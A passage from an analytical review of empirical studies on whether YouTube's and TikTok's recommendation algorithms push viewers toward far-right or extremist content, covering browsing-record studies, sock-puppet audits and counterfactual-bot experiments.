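The researchers then checked whether far-right viewing increased during a session, meaning a run of YouTube pages opened without a long break. A session ended if a person opened no further YouTube page within 60 minutes of opening a video, or within 10 minutes of opening a YouTube page that wasn't a video. Visiting other sites in between did not end the session. In sessions of at least 20 videos, the researchers gave each video a position between 0 and 1, so that the eleventh of 21 videos was at 0.5.

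Far-right videos were spread almost evenly through sessions, with slightly more near the start, and they made up a smaller share of long sessions than of short ones. If recommendations were pulling people toward extremes as they kept watching, these videos should have been more common near the end of sessions and in longer ones. This is good evidence against the rapid escalation that Chaslot's program simulated, but weaker evidence against a change over several years, like Caleb Cain's. After months of viewing, a personalized homepage could offer an extreme video at the start of a session. The averages also combine regular far-right viewers with newcomers, so a small number of people could have escalated without visibly changing them.

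Finally, the researchers compared what people watched on YouTube with the news sites they visited. Members of the far-right group were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites, and members of the anti-woke group were 2.2 times as likely. When people came to a right-wing or far-right video directly from a news site, the site was about half the time a right-wing or far-right one, such as Fox News or Breitbart.

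The researchers interpret this match as a sign that people bring their preferences to YouTube. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show whether the preferences or the YouTube viewing came first. If a man had moved to the far right because of YouTube and then begun to read Breitbart, his records would show the same match. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations might still increase how much the heaviest consumers watch. They conclude only that they found no evidence that YouTube systematically caused people to watch far-right videos, which doesn't rule out that it sometimes did.

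### A study that recorded the recommendations

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, filled the main gap in the Nielsen data. Through the survey company YouGov, they recruited 1,181 Americans who agreed to install a Chrome or Firefox extension. It ran between July 21 and December 31, 2020, for a median of 133 days per person. Whenever someone opened a YouTube video, the extension saved a copy of the page, including the recommendations (usually 20) and the "subscribe" button, whose wording changes once a viewer has subscribed to the channel.

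The researchers recruited extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed strong resentment over race or gender in an earlier survey, then weighted the results to resemble the adult population. Even after weighting, 51% of those who installed the extension were Democrats and 20% were Republicans, compared with 37% and 31% in the full survey, according to the supplement to an earlier version of the paper (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022). Most of the channels studied were on the right, so having too few Republicans may have led the study to understate the channels' audience. People did not seem to change their habits because researchers were watching. The extension also collected three months of earlier browsing history, and the share of time spent on these channels was about the same before and after installation.

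The researchers combined lists of channels from earlier studies and from groups that monitor hate. They labeled 322 channels "alternative" because these present discredited views on controversial topics as unfairly marginalized. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for 26% of the time participants spent on these channels. They labeled another 290 "extremist", including those of Stefan Molyneux and the white supremacist David Duke. By January 2021, only 213 of the extremist channels were still on YouTube, and participants had watched videos from 55 of them.

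Over the study period, 15.4% of participants saw at least one video from an alternative channel and 6.1% saw at least one from an extremist channel. Among those who watched any extremist videos, the median viewing time was 0.6 minutes a week, but a few people watched far more, which raised the mean to 8.1 minutes. 0.6% of all participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and 1.7% accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative ones.

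The heaviest viewers of extremist channels spent a median of 16 hours a week on YouTube as a whole, and the heaviest viewers of alternative channels spent 29 hours, compared with about 12 minutes for the typical participant. But 0.6% of the 1,181 participants is only about seven people, and the confidence interval runs from zero to 4.6%. The study shows that viewing is very concentrated, but it included too few of the heaviest viewers to describe them in much detail. The researchers also note that such people are hard to recruit.

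### Resentment, subscriptions and outside links

Many participants had answered a large national survey about their attitudes in late 2018, so Chen and colleagues could compare those answers with what the participants watched two years later. They measured hostile sexism on a scale from 1 to 5, using questions such as whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain about discrimination.

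Among the 851 people who answered the relevant questions, hostile sexism was the attitude that best predicted viewing. In the researchers' model, which adjusts for age, sex, race, education and the other attitudes, each extra point on the hostile sexism scale multiplies the expected time on extremist channels by about five (e^1.6) and on alternative channels by about five and a half (e^1.7). For an otherwise typical person, the model predicts 0.08 minutes a week on extremist channels at the lowest score and 51 minutes at the highest. The 51-minute estimate has a wide range, from 7 to 353 minutes, because few people watched much of this material.

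Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but only when the researchers left hostile sexism out of the model. People who scored high on one usually scored high on the other, which makes it hard to separate the two. Feelings toward Jews did not predict viewing. In the earlier supplement, Chen and colleagues added party affiliation to the model. The link between hostile sexism and time on extremist channels then fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant, but the link with alternative channels remained.

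The survey came before the viewing, which supports the idea that resentful people seek out these videos. But many participants had probably used YouTube for years by 2018. Chen and colleagues accept that recommendations could have introduced some people to such videos and increased their resentment before the survey.

Most views of these channels came from people who subscribed to them or to similar ones. For extremist videos, 55% of views came from subscribers to the channel that posted the video, and 85% came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. For alternative videos, the figures were 61% and 93%. By contrast, 38% of views of mainstream media videos came from people who did not subscribe to any mainstream media channel.

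Outside links were also important. A page outside YouTube came immediately before 47% of extremist views and 52% of alternative views. Some of these pages were on mainstream social media, but 9.3% of extremist views followed a visit to a little-used site such as 4chan or Gab. Outside links, though prominent in the paper's title, also preceded 42% of mainstream media views. The extremist audience stands out more for which sites it comes from than for how often it comes from outside YouTube.

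### What YouTube offered these viewers

The extension captured about 8.3 million recommendations. Mainstream media videos and the ordinary videos that make up most of YouTube accounted for 96.4% of what participants watched, and very few of the recommendations shown beside them pointed to alternative or extremist channels.

Recommendations were very different for people already watching such channels. When someone watched an alternative video, 48% of the recommendations beside it led to another alternative video, and 41% of those beside an extremist video led to another extremist one. This is evidence of narrowing rather than escalation.

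People's choices added to the effect. Alternative or extremist videos made up 54% of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos, but 74% of the recommendations that people followed there. Random walks like those of Horta Ribeiro's team omit this preference.

Chen and colleagues write that people who don't subscribe to these channels rarely see or follow recommendations to them. This is true of the average non-subscriber, but there are so many non-subscribers that a low rate among them can still add up to half the total. Subscribers to extremist channels received 45% of all recommendations for extremist videos and made 49% of the clicks on them, so people with no known subscription to an extremist channel accounted for slightly more than half of both. Some of these people may have been subscribers whom the researchers missed, because the extension could detect a subscription only when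 someone opened a video from that channel. Some were probably already watching an extremist or alternative video, so the recommendation did not take them from ordinary videos to extreme ones.

### Counting rabbit holes

Earlier writers had rarely defined a rabbit hole exactly, but Chen and colleagues set four conditions. The viewer must follow a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, and that video must be from a more extreme category than the one they were watching. The viewer must not subscribe to the recommended channel or to any other channel in its category.

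Suppose a woman watches a video about film-making and clicks on a recommended video from an extremist channel. The researchers count this as a rabbit hole only if she subscribes to no extremist channels, because they assume that anyone who already subscribes to one wanted such videos.

They applied the conditions one after another:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
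|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video was from a more extreme category | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel in that category | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Visits that met all four conditions and ended at an extremist channel made up 0.002% of all visits, and 1.0% of participants made at least one. Participants watched about 1.1 million videos, so without the survey weights these percentages would correspond to about 1,900 visits in the first row of the table, 110 in the last, and 22 that ended at an extremist channel.

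Rabbit holes made up one in 10,000 visits (first column), partly because the total includes every music video and cooking lesson that people watched. But 3.0% of participants experienced at least one in a few months (second column), which is about two-fifths of those who ever followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video. The share who reached an extremist channel in this way was 1.0% (confidence interval 0.3% to 1.8%), equal to about one-sixth of the 6.1% who watched any extremist video. The second column is the better measure of how many people encounter such videos through the recommender, and the first is the better measure of what YouTube usually does. Neither measures what happened to the people afterward.

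Chen and colleagues describe three of the cases in the earlier supplement:

- One participant searched for Dinesh D'Souza, a conservative commentator whose channel was on the alternative list. After watching one of his videos, the participant followed a recommendation to PragerU, a conservative media organization on the extremist list.
- Another watched a video from English Heritage, then one called "Stop The Steal.us" from an alternative channel. A recommendation then led to an extremist channel's video about supposed fraud in the 2020 election.
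- A third watched a WIRED video about the peoples of Middle-earth and followed a recommendation to a video about the ancient history of Ireland, from a channel on the extremist list.

The election case comes closest to what the critics described. In the first case, the viewer had gone looking for a right-wing commentator, and many people would dispute that PragerU is extremist. In the third, the recommended video may have contained nothing extreme, because the label applies to the whole channel. But the viewer had come from a video about fantasy, and the channel might later have introduced them to its politics. The count therefore includes some steps that look harmless or that the viewer partly intended.

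The count also leaves out some steps that could matter. The extension captured recommendations beside videos, so the count excludes those on the homepage. It also excludes moves from a mild alternative channel to a much harsher one with the same label, and people who subscribed before the study began, even if a recommendation first led them to the channel. It covers only Chrome and Firefox on computers, so it misses viewing on phones. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a lower bound on rabbit holes in 2020.

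Their definition of a rabbit hole covers single steps, but they also looked for the long series of steps that people usually mean by the term. Like Hosseinmardi's team, they found no sign that people watched more extremist or alternative videos as a session went on, or that longer sessions contained more of them.

### Comparing the two studies

The two studies report very different audience sizes because they count different things. The 0.05% figure is the average monthly share of users whose political viewing was mainly far right, while 6.1% is the share of participants who saw at least one extremist video over several months. Their figures for the amount of viewing are much closer. Far-right videos took up 0.30% of watch time in the Nielsen panel in 2019, and extremist videos made up 0.51% of views in 2020. These figures are only roughly comparable because the studies' lists of channels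 overlap but are not identical.

Both studies also found that about a third of far-right or extremist views came directly after another YouTube video. Chen and colleagues could also check whether the video had been among the recommendations. The recommendations they could identify account for only about 5% of all visits to alternative and extremist videos. This suggests the 36% in the Nielsen data is well above the share that really came from the sidebar. However, the 5% is probably too low, because the extension may have missed some recommendations and did not capture those on the homepage.

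In the 2020 data, viewers went directly from extremist videos to milder "alternative" ones slightly more often than the reverse. Chen and colleagues infer that people rarely moved back toward milder videos in this way, because only 0.8% of alternative views came directly after an extremist video, while 3.8% of extremist views came directly after an alternative one. But participants watched almost six times as many alternative videos as extremist ones, so the smaller percentage represents slightly more views. This fits the Nielsen data, in which people also left the far-right group for the anti-woke group.

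Together, the studies make it unlikely that the recommender regularly led large numbers of ordinary American viewers from mainstream videos to the far right in a single sitting. The direct evidence comes only from 2020, after YouTube had changed its recommendations, and Chen and colleagues say those changes may explain their result. Neither study covers people outside the United States or viewing on phones. Hosseinmardi's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania says in a summary that researchers need to study mobile viewing to understand online radicalization better.

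Chen and colleagues treat a subscription as a sign that a person wants a certain kind of video, which is reasonable when the question is what the recommender did in 2020. But *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* notes, in discussing their work, that a subscription can itself result from an earlier recommendation. If Cain had subscribed to Molyneux's channel after finding it through a recommendation, and had joined a study like theirs two years later, none of his visits to the channel would have counted as a rabbit hole, because he would already have been a subscriber.

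## Audits with trained accounts and with people following set rules

What people watch on YouTube depends on both the site's recommendations and their own choices, and browsing records cannot fully separate the two. Two teams tried to isolate the effect of the recommendations by removing the viewer's choices. One team built automated browsers with known political histories. The other recruited people, many using their own accounts, to click according to a fixed rule. Both teams found that YouTube tends to offer more of what a viewer already watches, and neither found much escalation.

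### One hundred thousand sock puppets

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained more than 100,000 sock puppets in five political groups, from very left to very right. Each puppet built up a one-sided history by watching 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from politicians, news outlets and pundits in its group. It then recorded the recommendations on its YouTube homepage, opened a random video from the training set and followed the "Up next" suggestions for 20 steps.

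The researchers used Twitter to measure each video's politics. They looked up the people who had tweeted the video and counted the well-known partisan figures those people followed. If L is the number of very-left figures and R is the number of very-right ones, then:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

If the people who tweeted a video follow 30 very-left figures and 90 very-right ones, its slant is (90 − 30) ÷ (90 + 30) = 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. A video counts as "right" from 0.2 and as "very right" from 0.6, so this one is "right".

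Rating each video separately avoids a problem in the earlier audits, which gave every video on a channel the same label. But the formula measures how one-sided a video's audience is, not how extreme its content is. A routine Fox News clip that only conservatives share could score +1, the same as a white nationalist's speech.

The training clearly shaped the homepage, especially for the very-right puppets:

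| Homepage recommendations | Very-left puppets | Very-right puppets |
|---|---|---|
| First video: from the puppet's own category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First video: from the puppet's side of politics | 77.0% | 81.7% |
| First video: from the opposite side | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| First eight videos: from the puppet's own category | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| First eight videos: from the puppet's side of politics | 57.2% | 68.7% |
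| First eight videos: from the opposite side | 23.0% | 14.3% |

The homepage strongly favored one side but still included some recommendations from the other. Of the eight recommendations a visitor typically sees without scrolling, a very-left puppet got an average of about two from the right, and a very-right puppet got about one from the left.

Haroon and colleagues also trained a few dozen puppets on Fox News alone. The first recommendation was almost always right-leaning, but only 21 of the 176 homepage recommendations came from Fox News itself. This fits with YouTube selecting candidate videos based on what people with similar tastes watch.

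### Following "Up next" for twenty steps

The researchers looked for escalation by tracking the average slant of the videos along the trail. It rose from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right puppets and moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left puppets. These changes were statistically significant but tiny, and the three more moderate groups showed none.

This result is weak evidence against a path from the mainstream to the extremes, because each average included only videos from the puppet's own category. If a center puppet had begun to receive very-right videos, the average for center videos would not have changed. The average for very-right puppets also could not change much, because a very-right video always scores between 0.6 and 1.

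For very-right puppets, the share of very-right videos jumped to 1.7 times its starting level at the first step, when YouTube's suggestion replaced the researchers' random choice. By step 20 it had fallen to 1.37 times the starting level, so the biggest increase came at the start. Among very-left puppets, the share of very-left videos stayed roughly stable.

Haroon and colleagues also counted how many recommended videos came from 4,150 "problematic" channels on lists compiled by Horta Ribeiro's team and by Ledwich and Zaitsev. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to a peak of 2.5% at the tenth. The share then declined, probably in part because the lists covered fewer of the channels that appeared later in the trail.

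Although recommendations of problematic channels were rare, 36.1% of the puppets received at least one. The share was 32% among left and center puppets and 40% among very-right puppets. Rare recommendations can reach many viewers because each trail has many steps. If every step had an independent 2% chance of leading to a problematic channel, about 33% of puppets (1 − 0.98²⁰) would encounter one within 20 steps.

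The 32% figure for center puppets supports part of the critics' case, because YouTube suggested "problematic" channels to puppets that had never watched them. A very-right history raised the chance of such a suggestion by only eight percentage points. But "problematic" covers socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web as well as white nationalists and QAnon conspiracy theorists, so a puppet that received one Jordan Peterson lecture would count the same as one that received a white nationalist's monologue.

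The researchers' summary became more cautious. In an earlier version, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), they wrote that recommendations direct users to "increasingly radical content". In the published paper, which uses the same 100,000 puppets, they report no meaningful increase in extremity and instead emphasize the growth in problematic channels.

### Real accounts and assigned clicks

Megan Brown's team at New York University studied 1,639 American YouTube users in fall 2020 (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*). The participants logged into their own accounts, so their recommendations reflected real viewing histories, and they installed a browser plug-in that recorded those recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of 24 starting videos, which covered a mix of political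 and nonpolitical topics.

Some participants clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a rule, such as always clicking on the second recommendation. Someone following such a rule can't favor or avoid political videos, so any trend in that group comes from what YouTube offers. The difference between the two groups shows the effect of people's own choices.

Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants when they chose their own videos, but not when they followed a set rule. Brown and colleagues conclude that the mild "echo chambers" on YouTube, in which viewers mostly see their own side, result more from people's behavior than from the algorithm.

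In both groups, the politics of the current video strongly predicted the politics of the next recommendations. The two most recent videos mattered most, and the effect of earlier ones faded quickly. Brown and colleagues call this narrowing a "content rabbit hole". They reserve "radicalization pathway" for recommendations that become both narrower and more extreme, and they found none on average. The range of recommendations narrowed as people went on, but it settled around moderately conservative videos for both Democrats and Republicans.

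These conclusions differ from those in the team's 2022 working paper, *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, which attributed the mild echo chambers to the algorithm. The team also changed its terms, so a reader who compared only the headlines might think that the findings had reversed. In 2022, the team found that few people fell into a "rabbit hole", which had to end in ideologically extreme content. In 2026, it found strong evidence of "content rabbit holes", which need only contain similar content.

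The 2022 analysis gives the clearest figure for how often people end up in rabbit holes. The researchers inspected the paths of 527 people who each followed a set rule for 20 steps. *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, their Brookings article, reports that 14 of the 527 people, or 2.7%, ended up in a rabbit hole. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 4.4%.

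A person counted toward the 2.7% if their recommendations were more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all recommendations in the study and had a variance below 0.4 on a political scale from −2 to +2. The first condition is relative, so some recommendations would qualify as extreme even if YouTube offered only moderate videos. The second allows a fair amount of variety, since a variance of 0.4 means videos typically differ from the average by about 0.6 points. The researchers' example of extreme content is anything more conservative than Fox News, a category that includes much that is far milder than white nationalism. The 2.7% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many people YouTube leads to the far right.

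### The drift to the right

Brown and colleagues did not expect the drift toward moderately conservative videos. They describe it as small but statistically significant, and much larger than the gap between what liberals and conservatives received. A conservative who starts with hard-right videos and ends with moderate ones has moved away from the extreme, so the drift is not escalation in the critics' sense.

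Haroon and colleagues found a similar tilt with their puppets. Of the first homepage recommendations for center puppets, 44.4% were right or very right, and only 30.1% were center. The researchers also trained a few dozen puppets on a balanced mix of 40% very-left, 40% very-right and 20% center videos, and these puppets' homepages leaned heavily to the right.

The two teams measured politics differently. Brown's team based its scores on the political forums where Reddit users had shared videos. Their agreement is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one method. But a 2023 study by a group at New York University Abu Dhabi found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's American recommendations, as the group notes in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. The direction of any general bias on YouTube remains uncertain.

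The cause is also unclear. Brown and colleagues write that the algorithm might favor conservative videos, or that YouTube might have more of them. The NESS's *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026) raises another possibility, that conservative videos have more of the signals the recommender responds to, such as views, watch time or likes.

### How closely the tests resemble ordinary viewing

The puppets always accepted the next suggestion. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their audit shows what would happen if people followed the recommendations, and that they have no data on what real users click. A person who gets a QAnon video after a cooking video can close it, and YouTube may then offer fewer like it. The 36.1% figure overstates the risk for that person, though it could understate the risk for someone drawn to conspiracy theories.

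The browsing records in Chen and colleagues' study suggest that the puppets' viewing histories were more exclusively political than almost any real person's. A history of 100 political videos and no music or sports gives the recommender an unusually clear signal, which may help explain why training changed the puppets' homepages so much, while party affiliation made no difference to the recommendations shown to Brown's participants, who followed set rules. The two results also concern different parts of the site, and Haroon and colleagues note that another audit found stronger personalization on the homepage than in "Up next". Brown's participants began with an assigned video, so their task did not test what a homepage might offer after years of viewing.

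None of the puppets signed in to a Google account, because Google requires phone verification and the researchers could not verify 100,000 accounts. The homepage results show that YouTube still personalized recommendations through cookies, small files that identify a browser. But a signed-in viewer's recommendations can also draw on other Google activity, which the puppets lacked.

A preliminary experiment suggests that visiting news articles on other sites may also affect what YouTube shows on its homepage. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) tested this with 100 puppets in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*. The design called for each puppet to visit 20 articles a day for five days. Some used Chrome, which allows Google to track visits to many other sites, and others used Brave, which blocks such tracking.

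The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the text of the recommended videos with claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. Similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome and did not rise in Brave. The rise was very small, and a video debunking a false claim could also score as similar to it. Still, the difference between the browsers suggests that puppets trained only on YouTube may miss part of what shapes a real person's recommendations.

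Brown's volunteers had real accounts, but they were few and not a random sample of Americans. Extremist viewing is concentrated among so few people that, at the rate Chen and colleagues found, a sample of 1,639 would include only about ten of the heaviest viewers, and even fewer among those who followed a rule. The study is good evidence about typical users in a single session, but it provides very little evidence about the heaviest viewers, among whom much of the harm would probably occur.

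### Audits published in 2026

Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, examined YouTube's News section in France during the 2022 presidential campaign. Their untrained puppets opened a random news video and then let autoplay run for four more. Over 12,000 sessions produced 1.31 million recommendations.

Among the politicians whose party the researchers could identify, those on the far left and far right received about 99% or more of the recommendations. The paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports 444,116 recommendations for the far left and 150,927 for the far right, but its statistical models use about 88,000 and 15,000. The smaller numbers fit better with the paper's total of about 303,000 for all YouTube creators, which include these politicians. By either count, moderate politicians received fewer than 1,500.

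This dominance was present from the first step and grew only slightly, so it is not escalation. Figeac and colleagues say their design cannot determine whether the recommender amplified these politicians or merely reflected what was on YouTube. Their classification of the 1,000 most recommended sources included only five channels from the moderate left and two from the center. Television channels received far more recommendations than politicians did, although the number fell from about 96,000 at the first step to 74,000 at the fifth. The audit shows that a feed can give great prominence to politicians at the extremes even without any viewing history.

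TikTok's main feed depends almost entirely on the recommender. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained new accounts on up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos in a day, then recorded their feeds for six days. In 323 successful runs, Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats.

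Differences in likes, comments, views and follower numbers did not explain the gap, and the researchers could not identify its cause. Their training videos were not perfectly matched, since the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones more often to officeholders. The researchers could classify only recommendations that had transcripts, roughly one-quarter of the total.

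Feeds became more partisan over the 27 weeks of the study. Because the researchers used new accounts every week, this trend reflects changes on TikTok as the election approached, not escalation in what one user saw. Within each week, political content spiked after training and then declined, though it stayed above the level that untrained accounts received.

Training does not always work. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not develop clearly partisan feeds. When an audit finds no political personalization, the training may have failed to give the accounts a political identity, so researchers need to check the training before they interpret the results.

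*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used puppet accounts that skipped videos outside their assigned interests. A language model judged whether each video matched those interests. The puppets watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the rest after a second or two. The researchers ran 68 of these accounts, mostly for 15 days after training.

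Accounts with a single political stance kept receiving mostly videos that shared it, with no drift toward either side. Four accounts that liked both left-wing and right-wing videos received far more from the left, and the left's share of their political videos grew from roughly 85% to 90%. The researchers suggest that current events may explain this. These accounts ran in January 2026, so the result is compatible with the Republican skew that Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2024, but it suggests that such a skew may not last.

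An account's topic affected its recommendations more than its stance did. In one part of the study, Pecher and colleagues trained eight accounts on each polarizing topic and also had them watch any cooking videos that appeared. The accounts trained on US politics received 5,117 videos on that topic in total, compared with 735 for the flat Earth, 126 for vaccines and six for climate change. Cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds of all but the political accounts. The popularity of cooking videos may explain some of this, but vaccine hashtags are also very popular on TikTok, so the researchers think popularity alone cannot account for the difference.

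## Bots that copy a real viewer and then let the algorithm choose

Haroon and colleagues' sock puppets watched only political videos, and Brown and colleagues' volunteers included very few heavy viewers of extreme videos. A later experiment avoided both problems by using bots that copied the viewing histories of real people, some of whom watched a lot of far-right material. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) found that the bots that then let the recommender choose watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those the real people went on to watch. The lead author had also led the study of Nielsen's browsing records from 2016 to 2019, and two other authors, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West, had worked on the 2019 audit of commenters.

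### Sixty shared videos, then four paths

Nielsen recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Hosseinmardi and colleagues extracted 24,871 histories, each of 120 consecutive videos, from the records of the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos.

The researchers gave each video the partisan score of its channel. Scores average zero, with positive scores for right-leaning channels and negative scores for left-leaning ones. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 0.08. A video counted as centrist if its score was within 0.08 of zero, right if it was between 0.08 and 0.16, and far right if it was higher. "Far right" is therefore a position on a scale built partly from Reddit data and need not mean white nationalism. In an earlier version of the paper, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) called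 this category "very right".

Only 144 histories, from 90 people, were heavy in far-right videos. They made up about 1% of the histories with any news viewing, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two. The researchers instead selected 93 of them, including all 17 in the heaviest group, and added 32 centrist histories. They call these 125 histories "focal users", although some people must have supplied more than one.

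For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos, so that all four had the same viewing record. They then took different paths for another 60 videos:

- The control bot watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched.
- The "up next" bot always took the top video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked at random from the top 30 sidebar videos.
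- The "random homepage" bot picked at random from the top 15 homepage videos.

YouTube can give different recommendations to two accounts with identical histories, so the researchers repeated the procedure an average of 2.6 times per history, producing 1,304 trajectories. The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to 10 minutes, which compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

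The researchers sorted the histories by their first 60 videos alone, which probably made a moderating effect harder to find. Some people in the far-right group may have watched more partisan videos than usual during that stretch and then returned to their normal viewing. Their later videos would be milder, which would narrow the gap between the control bot and the others.

### Subtracting one path from the other

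The researchers treat the difference between the two paths as a measure of what the person wanted, beyond what the recommender would have served:

preference = score of what the person watched − score of what the recommender served

Suppose a person's next three videos score 0.26, 0.20 and 0.14, for an average of 0.20. A bot with the same history takes the top sidebar video each time, and its videos score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.08, for an average of 0.12. The preference is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08, or one standard deviation. If the bot's videos had averaged 0.25, the preference would have been −0.05, meaning that the recommended videos were further to the right than the ones the person chose.

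The gap was positive for all three rules:

| How the bot chose | Baseline gap | Share of a standard deviation | Added for each far-right video in the first 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sidebar video | 0.029 | 36% | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 | 20% | 0.003 |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 59% | 0.002 |

The baseline gaps are modest. They are regression estimates rather than simple averages, and they apply to an artificial case, a history with no centrist, right or far-right videos in its first 60. The gap grows with far-right viewing. Other things equal, a person with 30 far-right videos among the first 60 would have a top-sidebar gap about 0.09 larger than someone with none, a difference of more than one standard deviation. For centrist viewers, the earlier version of the paper reports an effect size below 0.2, which researchers usually regard as small. The model explains only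 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap, so individual cases often departed from the pattern.

If recommendations escalated, the bots' videos would have become more partisan while the person's stayed much the same, so the gap between them should have shrunk as the bots watched more. The published estimate of this change is 0.000 per video. Because that figure is rounded, the estimated change could be as much as 0.03 over 60 videos, about as large as the baseline gap for the top sidebar video. The result is good evidence against steep escalation but doesn't rule out a slight drift.

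A positive gap means the bot's videos were further left than the person's, so a recommender that pushed everyone left would also appear to moderate far-right viewers. An additional experiment makes this explanation unlikely, because bots that copied people who watched mostly far-left videos also moved toward the center when they followed recommendations. In another check, each bot copying one of the 17 heaviest far-right histories subscribed to that person's three most-visited channels, and the results barely changed.

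The browsing records had shown that people who watched a burst of far-right videos tended to watch more of them afterward, but not whether this was because their interests had changed or because the recommender had responded with a flood of similar videos. In the bot experiment, the gap between the real viewers and their bots was larger after longer bursts, so the recommender was serving less partisan videos than these people went on to watch. Amir Ghasemian, a co-author of the study, wrote that the extra viewing was due to "a change in user preferences", according to Elizabeth Nolan Brown's article in the magazine Reason, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024). The experiment weakens the explanation that a flood of recommendations caused the extra viewing, but it doesn't show why the preferences changed. The burst itself may have changed them, and a recommendation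 may have started the burst.

### How quickly the recommender "forgets"

Critics had also accused YouTube of recommending problematic videos to people long after they had lost interest. To test this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots copy 44 far-right viewing histories for either 30 or 120 videos. The bots then switched to the history of a randomly chosen centrist.

Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations looked the same as those for a centrist viewer, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos from the far-right history. The homepage started out less partisan but changed more slowly. Its average became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos were still appearing after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the decline. In a University of Pennsylvania article by Reissman and Gardiner, *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*,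 Homa Hosseinmardi attributes the difference to the sidebar depending more on the video now playing and the homepage more on the person's preferences.

A heavy viewer might watch 30 videos in a day or two, while an occasional viewer might take weeks. The bots also changed their habits completely. A real person trying to leave far-right YouTube might click on one of the far-right videos still on their homepage, and the experiment did not measure how far that click would set them back.

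Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, ran a similar test on phones. Each of their 360 bots watched 30 videos from one political category and, in most cases, 30 from another. Bots with a far-right history needed an average of only 1.2 new videos to "escape" it. This is far fewer than 30 mainly because their definition of escape was easier to meet. It required homepage recommendations from the new category to outnumber those from the old one and keep doing so, but not to replace them entirely.

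The bots then watched 30 videos in a row, choosing the top video on the homepage each time, and the recommendations tended to return to the center. This shift was stronger from the far right than from the far left. The bots had artificial histories, but the results support the finding of Hosseinmardi's team that the recommender moves people at both extremes toward milder videos.

### Is the preference independent of the algorithm?

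Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations moderate what people watch compared with their "exogenous preferences", meaning preferences that come from outside the system. But the experiment measures what people wanted after they had watched at least 60 videos, and often after years on YouTube, so earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences.

Suppose the bots had copied 60 of the videos Caleb Cain watched in 2016. The control bot would have continued with right-wing creators, while the others might have received milder videos. Subtracting one result from the other would attribute the whole difference to Cain's preferences, even though he remembers YouTube recommending Stefan Molyneux to him in 2014.

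*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) gives a more exact way to state the objection. In its model, each user starts with a "true" preference for every item, and their later ratings depend on that preference, on everything they have seen since, and possibly on other people's feedback. The four bots share one history, so comparing them can show how the recommender responds to that history, but the comparison cannot separate the person's initial preference from the effect of what they have watched.

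Preferences may also keep changing. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a user whose tastes shift in response to recommendations, while the algorithm learns from the user's choices. The model shows that a feedback loop is possible, but doesn't measure how strong it is on YouTube.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) finds that people's choices reflect their beliefs about the algorithm as well as their interests. For example, someone who enjoys conspiracy videos might skip one to avoid filling the homepage with more. The control bot would copy the skip, and the subtraction would count it as a lack of interest.

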